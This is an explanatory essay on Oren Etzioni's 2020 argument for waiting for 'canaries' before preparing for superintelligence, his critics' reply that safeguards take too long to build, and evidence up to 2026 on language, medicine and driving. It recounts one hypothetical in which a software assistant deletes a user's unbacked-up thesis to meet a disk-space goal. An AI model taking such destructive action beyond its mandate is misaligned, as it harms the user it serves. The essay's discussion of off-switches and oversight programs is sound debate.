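# Etzioni's case for waiting for warning signs of superintelligence, and the reply that preparation takes too long to wait

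## Etzioni's case for waiting

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds people across the whole range of mental tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it will ever exist and about when to start preparing for it. In February 2020 the American computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that people should not seriously worry until AI reaches certain milestones, which he called canaries, after the caged birds whose collapse warned coal miners of gas. Critics replied that building safeguards might take longer than the time between such a warning and the arrival of superintelligence.

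Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across that same range of tasks without necessarily surpassing them. In Scientific American's October 2016 interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni explained that breadth is the hard part. He said one person can play the board game Go, cross a street and cook an omelet, while the AI systems of the day were "narrow savants" that each did one thing very well.

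Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Etzioni illustrates it in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (Communications of the ACM, 2018) with a user who asks a software assistant to cut hard disk use by 20 percent. The assistant deletes the user's doctoral thesis, which has not yet been backed up. Etzioni has known about the problem since at least 1994, when he and Daniel Weld wrote about the difficulty of defining harm for a machine. His disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is mostly about timing.

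In 2020 Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had founded the institute to work on AI's benefits and, according to Scientific American, to counter the message that AI could threaten humanity.

### The survey dispute of 2016

The canaries grew out of an earlier argument about *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book warned that a superintelligent machine could be catastrophic for humanity, and cited surveys in which AI researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive. Etzioni distrusted those surveys and ran his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long and significant records in the field. They were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence,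 an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) answered, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which let him add the last two rows together to get 92 percent. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats that figure, along with some of the fellows' comments, including one estimate of "centuries most likely". The conclusion in the subtitle of Etzioni's article was that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

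Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, while Bostrom had. More than half of the respondents in Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and his answer was counted as evidence that he was not worried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's figures would also have supported a headline saying that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also asked whether a catastrophe should be ignored because it is more than 25 years away, and noted that the same reasoning would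 dismiss climate change.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the survey measured. It asked when superintelligence would arrive, and a person can think a danger is distant but still grave. Still, only six of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. The survey is weaker evidence about human-level AI, which could come earlier, although Etzioni told Scientific American that he had asked about a system "as smart as people are in the broad sense".

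Etzioni's published response, dated 2 November 2016, was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he took to be agreement that scientists should judge AI risk from data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

### The search for an empirical test

A poll of experts doesn't show what evidence should change their minds. Etzioni was working on that question by the autumn of 2017, when an interviewer asked him which tasks would suggest that general AI was getting closer. "I like to call that the canary in the coal mine for A.I.," he answered in Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017). He named a much better understanding of language and good results on schoolchildren's standardized tests. His institute had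 already offered a $50,000 prize for software that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. More than 780 teams entered, and none scored above 60 percent even on the multiple-choice questions.

Etzioni made the full argument in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, which the Allen Institute for AI's *News Articles* page lists under MIT Technology Review, 20 February 2020. He begins with the fear that we might wake up one morning to find that a super-powerful AI exists, and with two books that take such a danger seriously, Bostrom's and the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. He says one can speculate about this endlessly, and prefers to ask what would alert us that superintelligence is near, a question that observation could answer. He proposes watching for fundamental new capabilities. He calls these warning signs canaries, and says one has collapsed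 when an AI program develops such a capability.

Etzioni first rejects two obvious candidates for a warning sign. One is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and which a machine passes when people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. Etzioni argues that a machine that passed would already have human-level intelligence, so the test would give no advance warning of it. He adds that many computer scientists believe superintelligence would follow quickly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the report of an expert poll that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, explains the reasoning behind that belief. If people can build a machine about as able as themselves, that machine might build a better one, which might build a better one again. A useful warning sign has to appear before this process can begin.

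The other candidate is winning at games. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, had beaten the world's best Go players, and other programs had mastered poker and the video game Quake III. Etzioni credits the people who framed the problem and designed the solution, while the machine ran the algorithm. He says this is why extending a success from one narrow task to the next takes years of further work. Even AlphaZero, a successor that taught itself world-class Go in hours, had not substantially widened its scope since 2017.

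The point about games is part of a broader claim about machine learning, the technique behind most of AI's recent successes. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni (2017) said that people choose the categories, such as cats and dogs, then collect and label the examples. A statistical algorithm then looks for the pattern that will predict the label of the next picture, and this "last mile" is all the machine contributes. In 2020 he wrote that saying machines learn is like saying baby penguins know how to fish, when their parents catch the fish, digest it and drop it into the chicks' mouths.

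### The four canaries

Etzioni's first canary, or warning sign, is the automatic formulation of learning problems. His example is a teenager who decides to learn to drive because she wants to be independent of her parents. She plans lessons and weekend practice, notices that her parallel parking is poor, works out that her angle was wrong, and listens to her instructor's advice about the mirrors. She has found the problem, framed it and gathered her own data. Etzioni held that machines could not even remotely replicate any of this, and that this warning sign did not look anywhere close to appearing.

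Etzioni's second "canary", or warning sign, is self-driving cars. He considers driving harder than earlier AI tasks because it requires life-critical decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world full of human drivers and pedestrians. Systems can fail badly in unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He was happy to see limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count self-driving cars as a warning sign "only when human-level driving is achieved".

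The third canary is an AI doctor, and Etzioni again excludes narrow successes. Software could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but that is only a small part of a doctor's job. An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, and it would have to come close to human doctors across a wide range of tasks and unforeseen circumstances. Unlike the Turing test, this canary does not require the machine to pass as human.

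The fourth is a limited Turing test, in which an AI must hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic. As a small experiment, Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. The sentence follows the pattern of the Winograd schemas, test items proposed by the computer scientist Hector Levesque in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on everyday knowledge. To see that "it" is the trophy, a listener has to know that large things do not fit into small ones. Etzioni remarks that if AI cannot work out what "it" refers to, it is hard to believe that AI is about to take over the world.

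Some of these criteria are easier to check than others. Human-level driving could perhaps be checked against accident records, but whether a conversation is "substantive" and "rich" depends largely on who is judging it. Etzioni attached no scores or dates to any of the four criteria and called the list illustrative. He was clearer about when to act, writing of the moment when "a canary" collapses, which suggests that one is enough. He also agreed with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that worrying about AI turning evil is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but only until the canaries start dying.

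### Why waiting would be reasonable

Someone could agree that none of Etzioni's warning signs has appeared and still want to prepare now because the stakes are so high. Etzioni attributes to Bostrom and others the view that we must plan for very improbable disasters as though they were inevitable, because the consequences are so profound. He calls this argument silly, since it could justify almost anything, and compares it to Pascal's wager. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal held that it is rational to live as if the Christian God exists, however unlikely that may be, because the penalty for being wrong is everlasting hell. Etzioni asks the reader to imagine an anti-Christian God who promises everlasting hell for every Christian act. This God is also highly improbable and the punishment is also infinite, so by the same reasoning we should avoid Christian acts. Etzioni concludes that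 arguments based on infinite penalties are flawed, because they can support contradictory beliefs.

Etzioni also argues that worry about superintelligence without empirical canaries is "a distraction from addressing existing issues". He names AI's effect on employment and the risk of discrimination when courts use it in sentencing or lenders use it in credit scoring. He did not oppose all regulation. In Communications of the ACM he had proposed rules for AI applications, including a ban on AI weapons and a requirement that software disclose that it is not human, while leaving research alone. But he thought controls on the whole field would do more harm than good. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2017, he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, wrote that AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft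 collisions, and that slowing it down would put such gains at risk. They saw some reason to watch vigilantly for signs of AI running amok, but thought a runaway superintelligence too speculative to justify limits on development at that time.

Etzioni's last argument is that waiting is safe. Once a canary collapses, he writes, "we will have ample time" before human-level AI emerges to design robust off-switches and to identify red lines that AI must not cross. He does not say in the article how many years that is, or how many the work would need. His earlier writing describes the work in more detail. In the Stevens lecture he called for an "impregnable" off switch on any AI system. In the essay with his father, he proposed "AI Guardians", oversight programs that would keep other AI systems within set limits, for instance by stopping a driverless car that had learned to speed from the traffic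 around it. People would oversee both the guardians and the systems they monitored, and could shut either down. He and his father admitted that they knew of no way to construct a perfect system.

This confidence rests on the view that machines, however smart they become, "have no goals or motivations of their own", as the essay in Issues in Science and Technology puts it. The lecture makes the same point by separating intelligence from autonomy. AlphaGo could choose a move but could not decide to play a different game. If that holds for much stronger systems, an off-switch is an ordinary piece of engineering, and it does little harm to wait until a machine that needs one is close to being built.

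Etzioni's case depends heavily on there being "ample time". In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, notes posted within days of the article's publication, Englander (2020) observed that if that time turned out to be short, Etzioni's own reasoning would call for worrying much sooner.

### The Stanford conversation

Etzioni discussed the canaries again that autumn in a recorded conversation with the philosopher John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The conversation was prompted by GPT-3, a new language model from OpenAI that produced fluent text by predicting the next word. GPT-3 impressed Etzioni, but it did not change his view. He said in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that the field had been this excited before, about explanation-based learning when he was an undergraduate, about expert systems, and much earlier about the Logic Theorist,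 a 1950s program that proved theorems in formal logic. People had thought then that human-level intelligence must be close. He said GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence in the rich way a ten-year-old does.

Etzioni now described the canaries as "trip wires" as well as harbingers. If they go off, he said, AI is a lot closer than we thought. Otherwise the danger is still hypothetical, "decades, maybe even centuries out". He also restated the first canary in more technical terms, as a program that labels its own data and formulates its own loss function, the formula that scores how wrong its answers are. Etchemendy thought this was the best of the four canaries.

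Etchemendy and Etzioni differed over the Turing test. Etchemendy doubted that passing it would prove much, because the programs that did well were built to fool people, for example by changing the subject when they had no sensible answer. Etzioni agreed about the test as people had run it, and quoted the journalist John Markoff's description of it as a test of human gullibility. But he thought a true test would be careful, methodical and comprehensive. Before any chat about films or the weather, he would give the program the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay questions. The essay would have to be coherent, not just sound coherent.

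Near the end of his article, Etzioni said that the canaries had not yet fallen, but that he was not suggesting that we "rest on our laurels and be completely complacent". In the meantime, he recommended research on cooperation, natural language and how people and AI interact. He did not mention off-switches or red lines.

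## The reply that preparation must start before the signs

Waiting for a warning sign is safe only if enough time remains afterwards to build the safeguards. Stuart Russell made the underlying point in October 2019, before Etzioni's article appeared. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long it will take to prepare and carry out a solution. The article adapts a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, published the same month.

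Russell was therefore answering Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, not Etzioni's canaries, which were proposed four months later. When Etzioni later endorsed Ng's remark, other people used Russell's argument against Etzioni. In the same chapter, Russell criticises Etzioni for other things, such as comparing fear of AI to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell replied that nobody would accuse nuclear engineers of Luddism for wanting to control a fission reaction.

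Russell argues that if we detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, we would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed". He also thought Ng's comparison was false, because people are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He suggested comparing AI research instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

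Russell's argument requires only that nobody knows how long it will take to make AI safe. Someone who claimed it would take decades would have to defend that figure, but Russell gives no figure. If the work takes two years, people who started early will have wasted some effort, but if it takes twenty, people who started late may have no way to catch up.

### How far the asteroid example reaches

The asteroid example is a good reply to Ng because it shows that a danger 50 years away can justify action today. It also counts against the 25-year horizon that Etzioni used in 2016.

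Russell's asteroid analogy is weaker against Etzioni's canaries, because in the story astronomers have already found the asteroid and know its path and year of impact. Etzioni could reply that this is the kind of evidence he is asking for, and that he would also start work once he had it. The disagreement is about what to do before there is any such evidence.

Planetary defence is a closer parallel. NASA pays for telescopes that search the sky for dangerous asteroids, and in September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no threat to Earth, to test whether the impact would change its orbit, which it did. The sky surveys resemble watching for canaries, and Etzioni would not object to them. DART is the better match for the preparation-time reply, because NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids before it had found one that needed deflecting.

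Even this parallel is imperfect. Asteroids have hit Earth before, so astronomers can estimate how often large ones arrive, while nobody has ever seen a superintelligence. DART's engineers could also practise on a real asteroid, whereas AI researchers in 2020 had no superintelligent system to practise on, and it is unclear how much they could have learned from weaker ones. But another difference supports preparing early, since people are trying to build superintelligence and no one is trying to bring an asteroid to Earth.

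### The replies of February 2020

The most detailed reply, *Response to Oren Etzioni*, appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people worry about AI risk. It goes through his article paragraph by paragraph and accepts much of it. The respondent agrees that success at games is inconclusive, that machines could not yet frame their own learning problems, and that they probably would not do so within ten years. The respondent also agrees that AI doctors would be a good warning sign, because human-level AI would then be close, but asks whether we shouldn't start preparing before that point.

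The respondent, writing while COVID-19 was spreading, then applies Etzioni's reasoning to disease. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, but a local outbreak will always give some warning. By Etzioni's logic, a government should give its public health agencies no money for pandemics until an outbreak is spreading, and should focus on seasonal flu instead. The parallel shows that a reliable warning sign is not enough when the response needs laboratories, stockpiles and trained staff that take years to build. It shares a weakness with the asteroid comparison, since pandemics have happened many times and superintelligence has not.

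In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, Aryeh Englander instead listed what Etzioni seemed to concede. On Englander's reading, Etzioni accepts that superintelligence would be incredibly dangerous if we did nothing about it, and that it would follow human-level AI too quickly for preparation to wait until then. Englander also thought Etzioni would side with the people he calls alarmists if he expected human-level AI much sooner, or if he thought its probability was more than tiny. Englander was less sure that Etzioni would support some early work if it took nothing away from present problems. This reading is generous in places, since Etzioni attributed the belief that superintelligence would follow quickly to "many computer scientists" and did not say that he shared it. Still, the list makes the dispute look much narrower than the two sides' rhetoric suggests.

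One commenter reduced Etzioni's case to four steps: the chance of human-level AI within a couple of decades is trivial; canaries will collapse before it arrives; there will then be ample time to prepare; therefore AI poses no significant existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). The commenter objected that the conclusion fails if there is a real chance that the time will not be ample. Etzioni's actual conclusion was milder, that we should not seriously worry yet, but it also assumes ample time, so the same objection applies.

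The LessWrong respondent also thought that Etzioni had contradicted himself about that step. Etzioni first says that the canaries would show that superintelligence is "around the corner" and that they mark "inflection points for the field of AI", but a few paragraphs later he promises ample time after one collapses. These claims are in tension, though both could be true, because an inflection point could come 15 years before human-level AI and 15 years might be ample. A milestone that AI reaches only when it is nearly as capable as a person is good evidence that human-level AI is near, but it leaves little time to prepare. If a milestone comes early enough to leave more time, people will reasonably doubt that it means anything. Etzioni rejected the Turing test for coming too late, and his AI doctor may also come too late because it needs such broad abilities.

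Another commenter on Englander's notes questioned whether a canary's collapse would help with safety work at all. The commenter compared waiting for one to putting off an assignment, given in August and due the following March, until it snows. Snow is a poor sign that the deadline is near, and it does nothing to get the assignment done. In a more technical example, the commenter supposed that self-driving cars need 100 million hours of recorded driving, which a company will take five years to collect. The canary would then collapse in five years, when the data are complete, and the commenter asked what a safety researcher could do on that day that was impossible before.

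Englander gives a partial answer in his own notes. Before society could rely on self-driving cars and AI doctors, engineers would have to solve more limited versions of the safety problem, so by the time a canary collapsed, they might have methods that nobody has today. He says that whether those methods would work for human-level AI is a separate debate. But a commenter on the LessWrong response pointed out that early research can show which competing approach to AI is most likely to lead to a safe design. That knowledge is useful only while people can still choose between the approaches.

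### Pascal's wager

The LessWrong respondent answers Etzioni's comparison with Pascal's wager by arguing that the probability is not tiny. People wear seatbelts and insure their houses, though the respondent thinks a car crash on any given day or a house fire in any given year is less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, which is too high a probability for a Pascal's wager.

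In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) states the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He grants that this rule could forbid almost anything if people were free to claim tiny probabilities of enormous disasters. But he thinks this worry is irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. He suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

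These answers rebut the comparison with Pascal, which depends on infinite stakes and negligible odds, but they do not show that the odds are high. The 5 percent figure is an opinion, and Etzioni had argued in 2016 about how much weight such opinions deserve. We can also use Price's rule to decide which risks to take seriously, but not how much to spend on them or when.

However, Etzioni's own survey makes the comparison hard to defend. Most of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, and the case for starting early does not require it to arrive within 25 years. As Dafoe and Russell pointed out in 2016, Bostrom had explicitly said that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

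### Distraction from present harms

Etzioni also said that worrying about superintelligence before warning signs appear distracts from existing problems. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of this claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants worried more about these problems than about catastrophe throughout.

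In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

Etzioni was talking about regulation, though, and a reader can stay worried about biased lending while a legislature spends its time on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

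Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reviewed some of that institutional evidence and found little sign of distraction. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. Removing biased material from training data may reduce present harms but do little about existential ones, so someone with a fixed budget might have to choose.

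The distraction argument is therefore plausible in some cases but poorly supported as a general claim. Even where starting early is a distraction, that drawback gives no reason to think that starting late is safe.

### Waiting as a condition

The dispute is easier to see with two quantities. Let L be the warning time, the years between the first canary's collapse and the arrival of AI dangerous enough to need the safeguards. Let P be the preparation time, the years needed to develop adequate technical safeguards and rules and put them in place. If work starts only when the canary collapses, it finishes in time only if

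L ≥ P.

If people have already done H years of useful work by then, the condition becomes

L + H ≥ P.

Etzioni's "ample time" is the claim that L is comfortably larger than P. Russell's point is that nobody knows P in advance.

To illustrate how much this uncertainty matters, suppose that L and P are independent and each equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20 years. These invented numbers give nine equally likely combinations.

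| | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P = 5** | In time | In time | In time |
| **P = 10** | Late, unless H = 10 | In time | In time |
| **P = 20** | Late even if H = 10 | Late, unless H = 10 | In time |

Waiting for the warning leaves too little time in three of the nine cases. Starting ten years earlier leaves too little time in only one, where the warning lasts 5 years and the work takes 20. The warning time L and the preparation time P have the same average, a little under 12 years, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that there was just enough time, which is false in a third of the cases.

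These results depend on the assumption that L and P are independent. If fast progress in AI also sped up safety research, so that L and P were always equal, waiting would never fail. If shorter warnings always came with longer preparation, waiting would fail in one case out of three, and a ten-year head start would not help. The example also treats a year of early work as equal to a year of later work, which is optimistic if some early work turns out to be misdirected.

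The condition also assumes that people notice the collapse and act on it at once. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this when they discuss a similar argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints on the way to superintelligence and can intervene at any of them. AI systems can develop new abilities that nobody predicted, experts may disagree about what those abilities mean, and competing companies have reasons to play down the danger. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory joined. If people argue for three years about whether a canary has collapsed, L shrinks by three years.

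Whether a head start is worth funding depends on its cost. In the same example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that dangerous AI will arrive and that missing safeguards would then lead to disaster. A ten-year head start cuts the chance of being late by two-ninths, or 22 percentage points, and so cuts the chance of disaster by about 2.2 points. It is worth funding if it costs less than about 2 percent of the value of what the disaster would destroy. At a 1 percent chance, the limit falls to about 0.2 percent, which is still an enormous sum if the loss is a civilisation. At one in a billion, the sum is large only because the loss is so vast, and Etzioni's objection to Pascal applies again.

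A modest research programme easily passes this test. According to *Book Review: Human Compatible*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Russell ends his chapter on the debate with a quotation about how little sceptics and believers disagree. Both think that "a couple of bright people" should start on preliminary aspects of the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. Etzioni has little reason to object to work on that scale. A commenter on Englander's notes thought that Etzioni differed from his critics less about facts than about values, since he did not rank existential risk above nearly everything else and worried more that regulation would cut off AI's benefits.

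Restrictions on AI development have much greater drawbacks than research. They could delay the medical and safety benefits that Etzioni and his father listed in 2017, and not knowing P does not by itself justify risking that delay now. Canaries may be more useful for deciding whether to impose restrictions than for deciding whether to begin research. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for identifying early warning signs of transformative progress in AI and discussed how such signs could help people govern it in advance. A government could fund research before any canary collapses and wait until afterwards to impose restrictions, provided that it had already worked out what they would be.

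## How much warning the canaries have given

The warning time L starts when the first of Etzioni's canaries collapses. Going by the wording of his 2020 article, the first one collapsed around March 2023, when AI became able to hold a substantive conversation. AI has since met most of his criterion for framing learning problems, and parts of his criteria for medicine and driving.

### Conversation

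Etzioni's evidence that AI could not hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic" was Alexa's failure to answer a question about a trophy and a carry-on. Alexa was a poor guide to the state of the art even then. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the record on the original Winograd schemas from 63 to 71 percent. Later that year, in *WinoGrande*, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at Etzioni's own institute reported a system that got 90 percent right, close to the human score of about 92. But they suspected that programs were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, so they wrote a larger set without those patterns. The best program scored 79 percent on the new set, and people scored 94.

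Etzioni proposed a better test in the Stanford HAI conversation, starting with the full SAT. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that its model GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics. The SAT had dropped its essay by then, but GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6 on the essays of the GRE, the American graduate school exam, which is about average for test takers. It could also discuss law, history or programming at length. It made mistakes, but Etzioni's criterion for this canary set no standard of accuracy.

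AI has since passed a version of the Turing test, which Etzioni had rejected as a canary because it would come too late. In an experiment published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, 284 participants held five-minute text chats with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told the models to play a humanlike character, participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the person 73 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. Without that instruction, the figure for GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent, which supports Etchemendy's view that success depends on fooling people. The Week's *The god in the machine* took the result as a sign of fast progress but concluded that human-level AI had not arrived.

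### Framing learning problems

At Stanford, Etzioni described his first canary as a program that labels its own data and formulates its own loss function. By 2025 researchers had built programs that did both. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns. On 83 percent of the tasks, these formulas worked better than the ones human experts had written. In 2024 Chris Lu and colleagues used a language model to propose new loss functions for training other language models.

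*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to Etzioni's description. Their model invents programming problems and earns more reward for problems it can solve only some of the time. It then tries to solve them, checks its answers by running the code, and trains on the results. Without any problems written by people, it did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

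By the Stanford description, this canary had collapsed by May 2025. The original article sets a higher standard, because its teenager has her own reason for learning to drive. Zhao and colleagues chose what their model should get better at and which three kinds of problem it could invent. Later systems have a much wider choice of what to work on. According to The National Interest (2026), Anthropic warned in early June 2026 that its models were close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Such a system would have to work out which abilities its successor lacked and how to train them, although people could still set the overall goal.

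In 2020, Etzioni's critic on LessWrong agreed with him that machines probably wouldn't frame their own learning problems within ten years. By the narrower definition, they did so in about five. The critic could argue for starting early without that forecast, but Etzioni's case for waiting depended on forecasts like it.

### Medicine

Google trained a language model called AMIE for medical conversations and tested it on one part of the AI doctor's job, interviewing patients. In a trial that Tao Tu and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, actors played patients in 159 cases. They consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The text format put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they were used to seeing and examining their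 patients.

In 2025 Microsoft tested an AI system on harder diagnoses, using 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system had to ask questions and order tests before it named the disease. Its best version was right in 85.5 percent of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 percent. But the doctors had to work without the books, colleagues and search engines they would normally use.

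Most of the evidence from real patients is about AI assisting clinicians. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits in which clinicians remained in charge. Clinicians who had an AI program checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those who did not.

These studies show that AI can interview and diagnose patients, at least in tests. None of them examined an AI that cared for patients by itself "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances", as Etzioni required, so they show only part of his warning sign.

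### Driving

Etzioni's standard for this canary was human-level driving. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

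By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with police-recorded crashes involving human drivers in the same areas, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also corrects for the roughly one in three that people never report.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
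|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The cars were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected at the rate for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians, one of Etzioni's worries in 2020, were 93 percent less common than with human drivers.

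These are the company's own figures, but the result has been consistent across studies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries. A later peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Insurance claims give a partial check, because they don't depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study covering 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 90 percent fewer than people driving new cars with modern safety aids.

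Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways, however. In November 2026, after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, California's motor vehicle department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways and banned them from the state's freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

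In the Stanford HAI conversation, Etchemendy and Etzioni both worried that a jury would punish a much safer technology for one mistake that an attentive person would have avoided. California's ban looks similar, but the crash statistics cover other roads, so they cannot show that the ban was wrong.

The canary of human-level driving has also partly collapsed. Human-level driving could mean crashing no more often than people do, a standard Waymo has easily met on city streets. It could also mean coping with all the roads that people cope with. Waymo has not met that standard, since a human driver can handle freeway roadworks and set off for a town where no taxi company operates.

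### Whether people recognise a collapse

In 2017 the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no milestone would make people agree that it was time to act. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they were with two people working for the experimenters who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building. He thought AI would never provide an equivalent. Researchers would always know how hard their latest program had been to build and how badly it could fail, so human-level AI would keep feeling distant.

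Etzioni's own institute provided an early test of this argument. In 2017 he named good results on schoolchildren's standardized tests as a canary. In September 2019 the institute announced that its program Aristo had answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. The list of canaries Etzioni published five months later did not include standardized tests. He may have decided that such exams were narrower than they looked, as Yudkowsky expected people to do with each milestone.

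The disagreement has continued since then. In September 2026, McQue (2026) published *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide that sorts the participants into factions. At a panel that November, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*.

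Yudkowsky was right that the milestones would not produce a consensus. But this only weakly supports his wider theory, because people disagree about almost any public question, and sceptics may be right that the milestones reached so far do not mean superintelligence is near. Action also does not always require a consensus, and some governments have passed laws on advanced AI without one.

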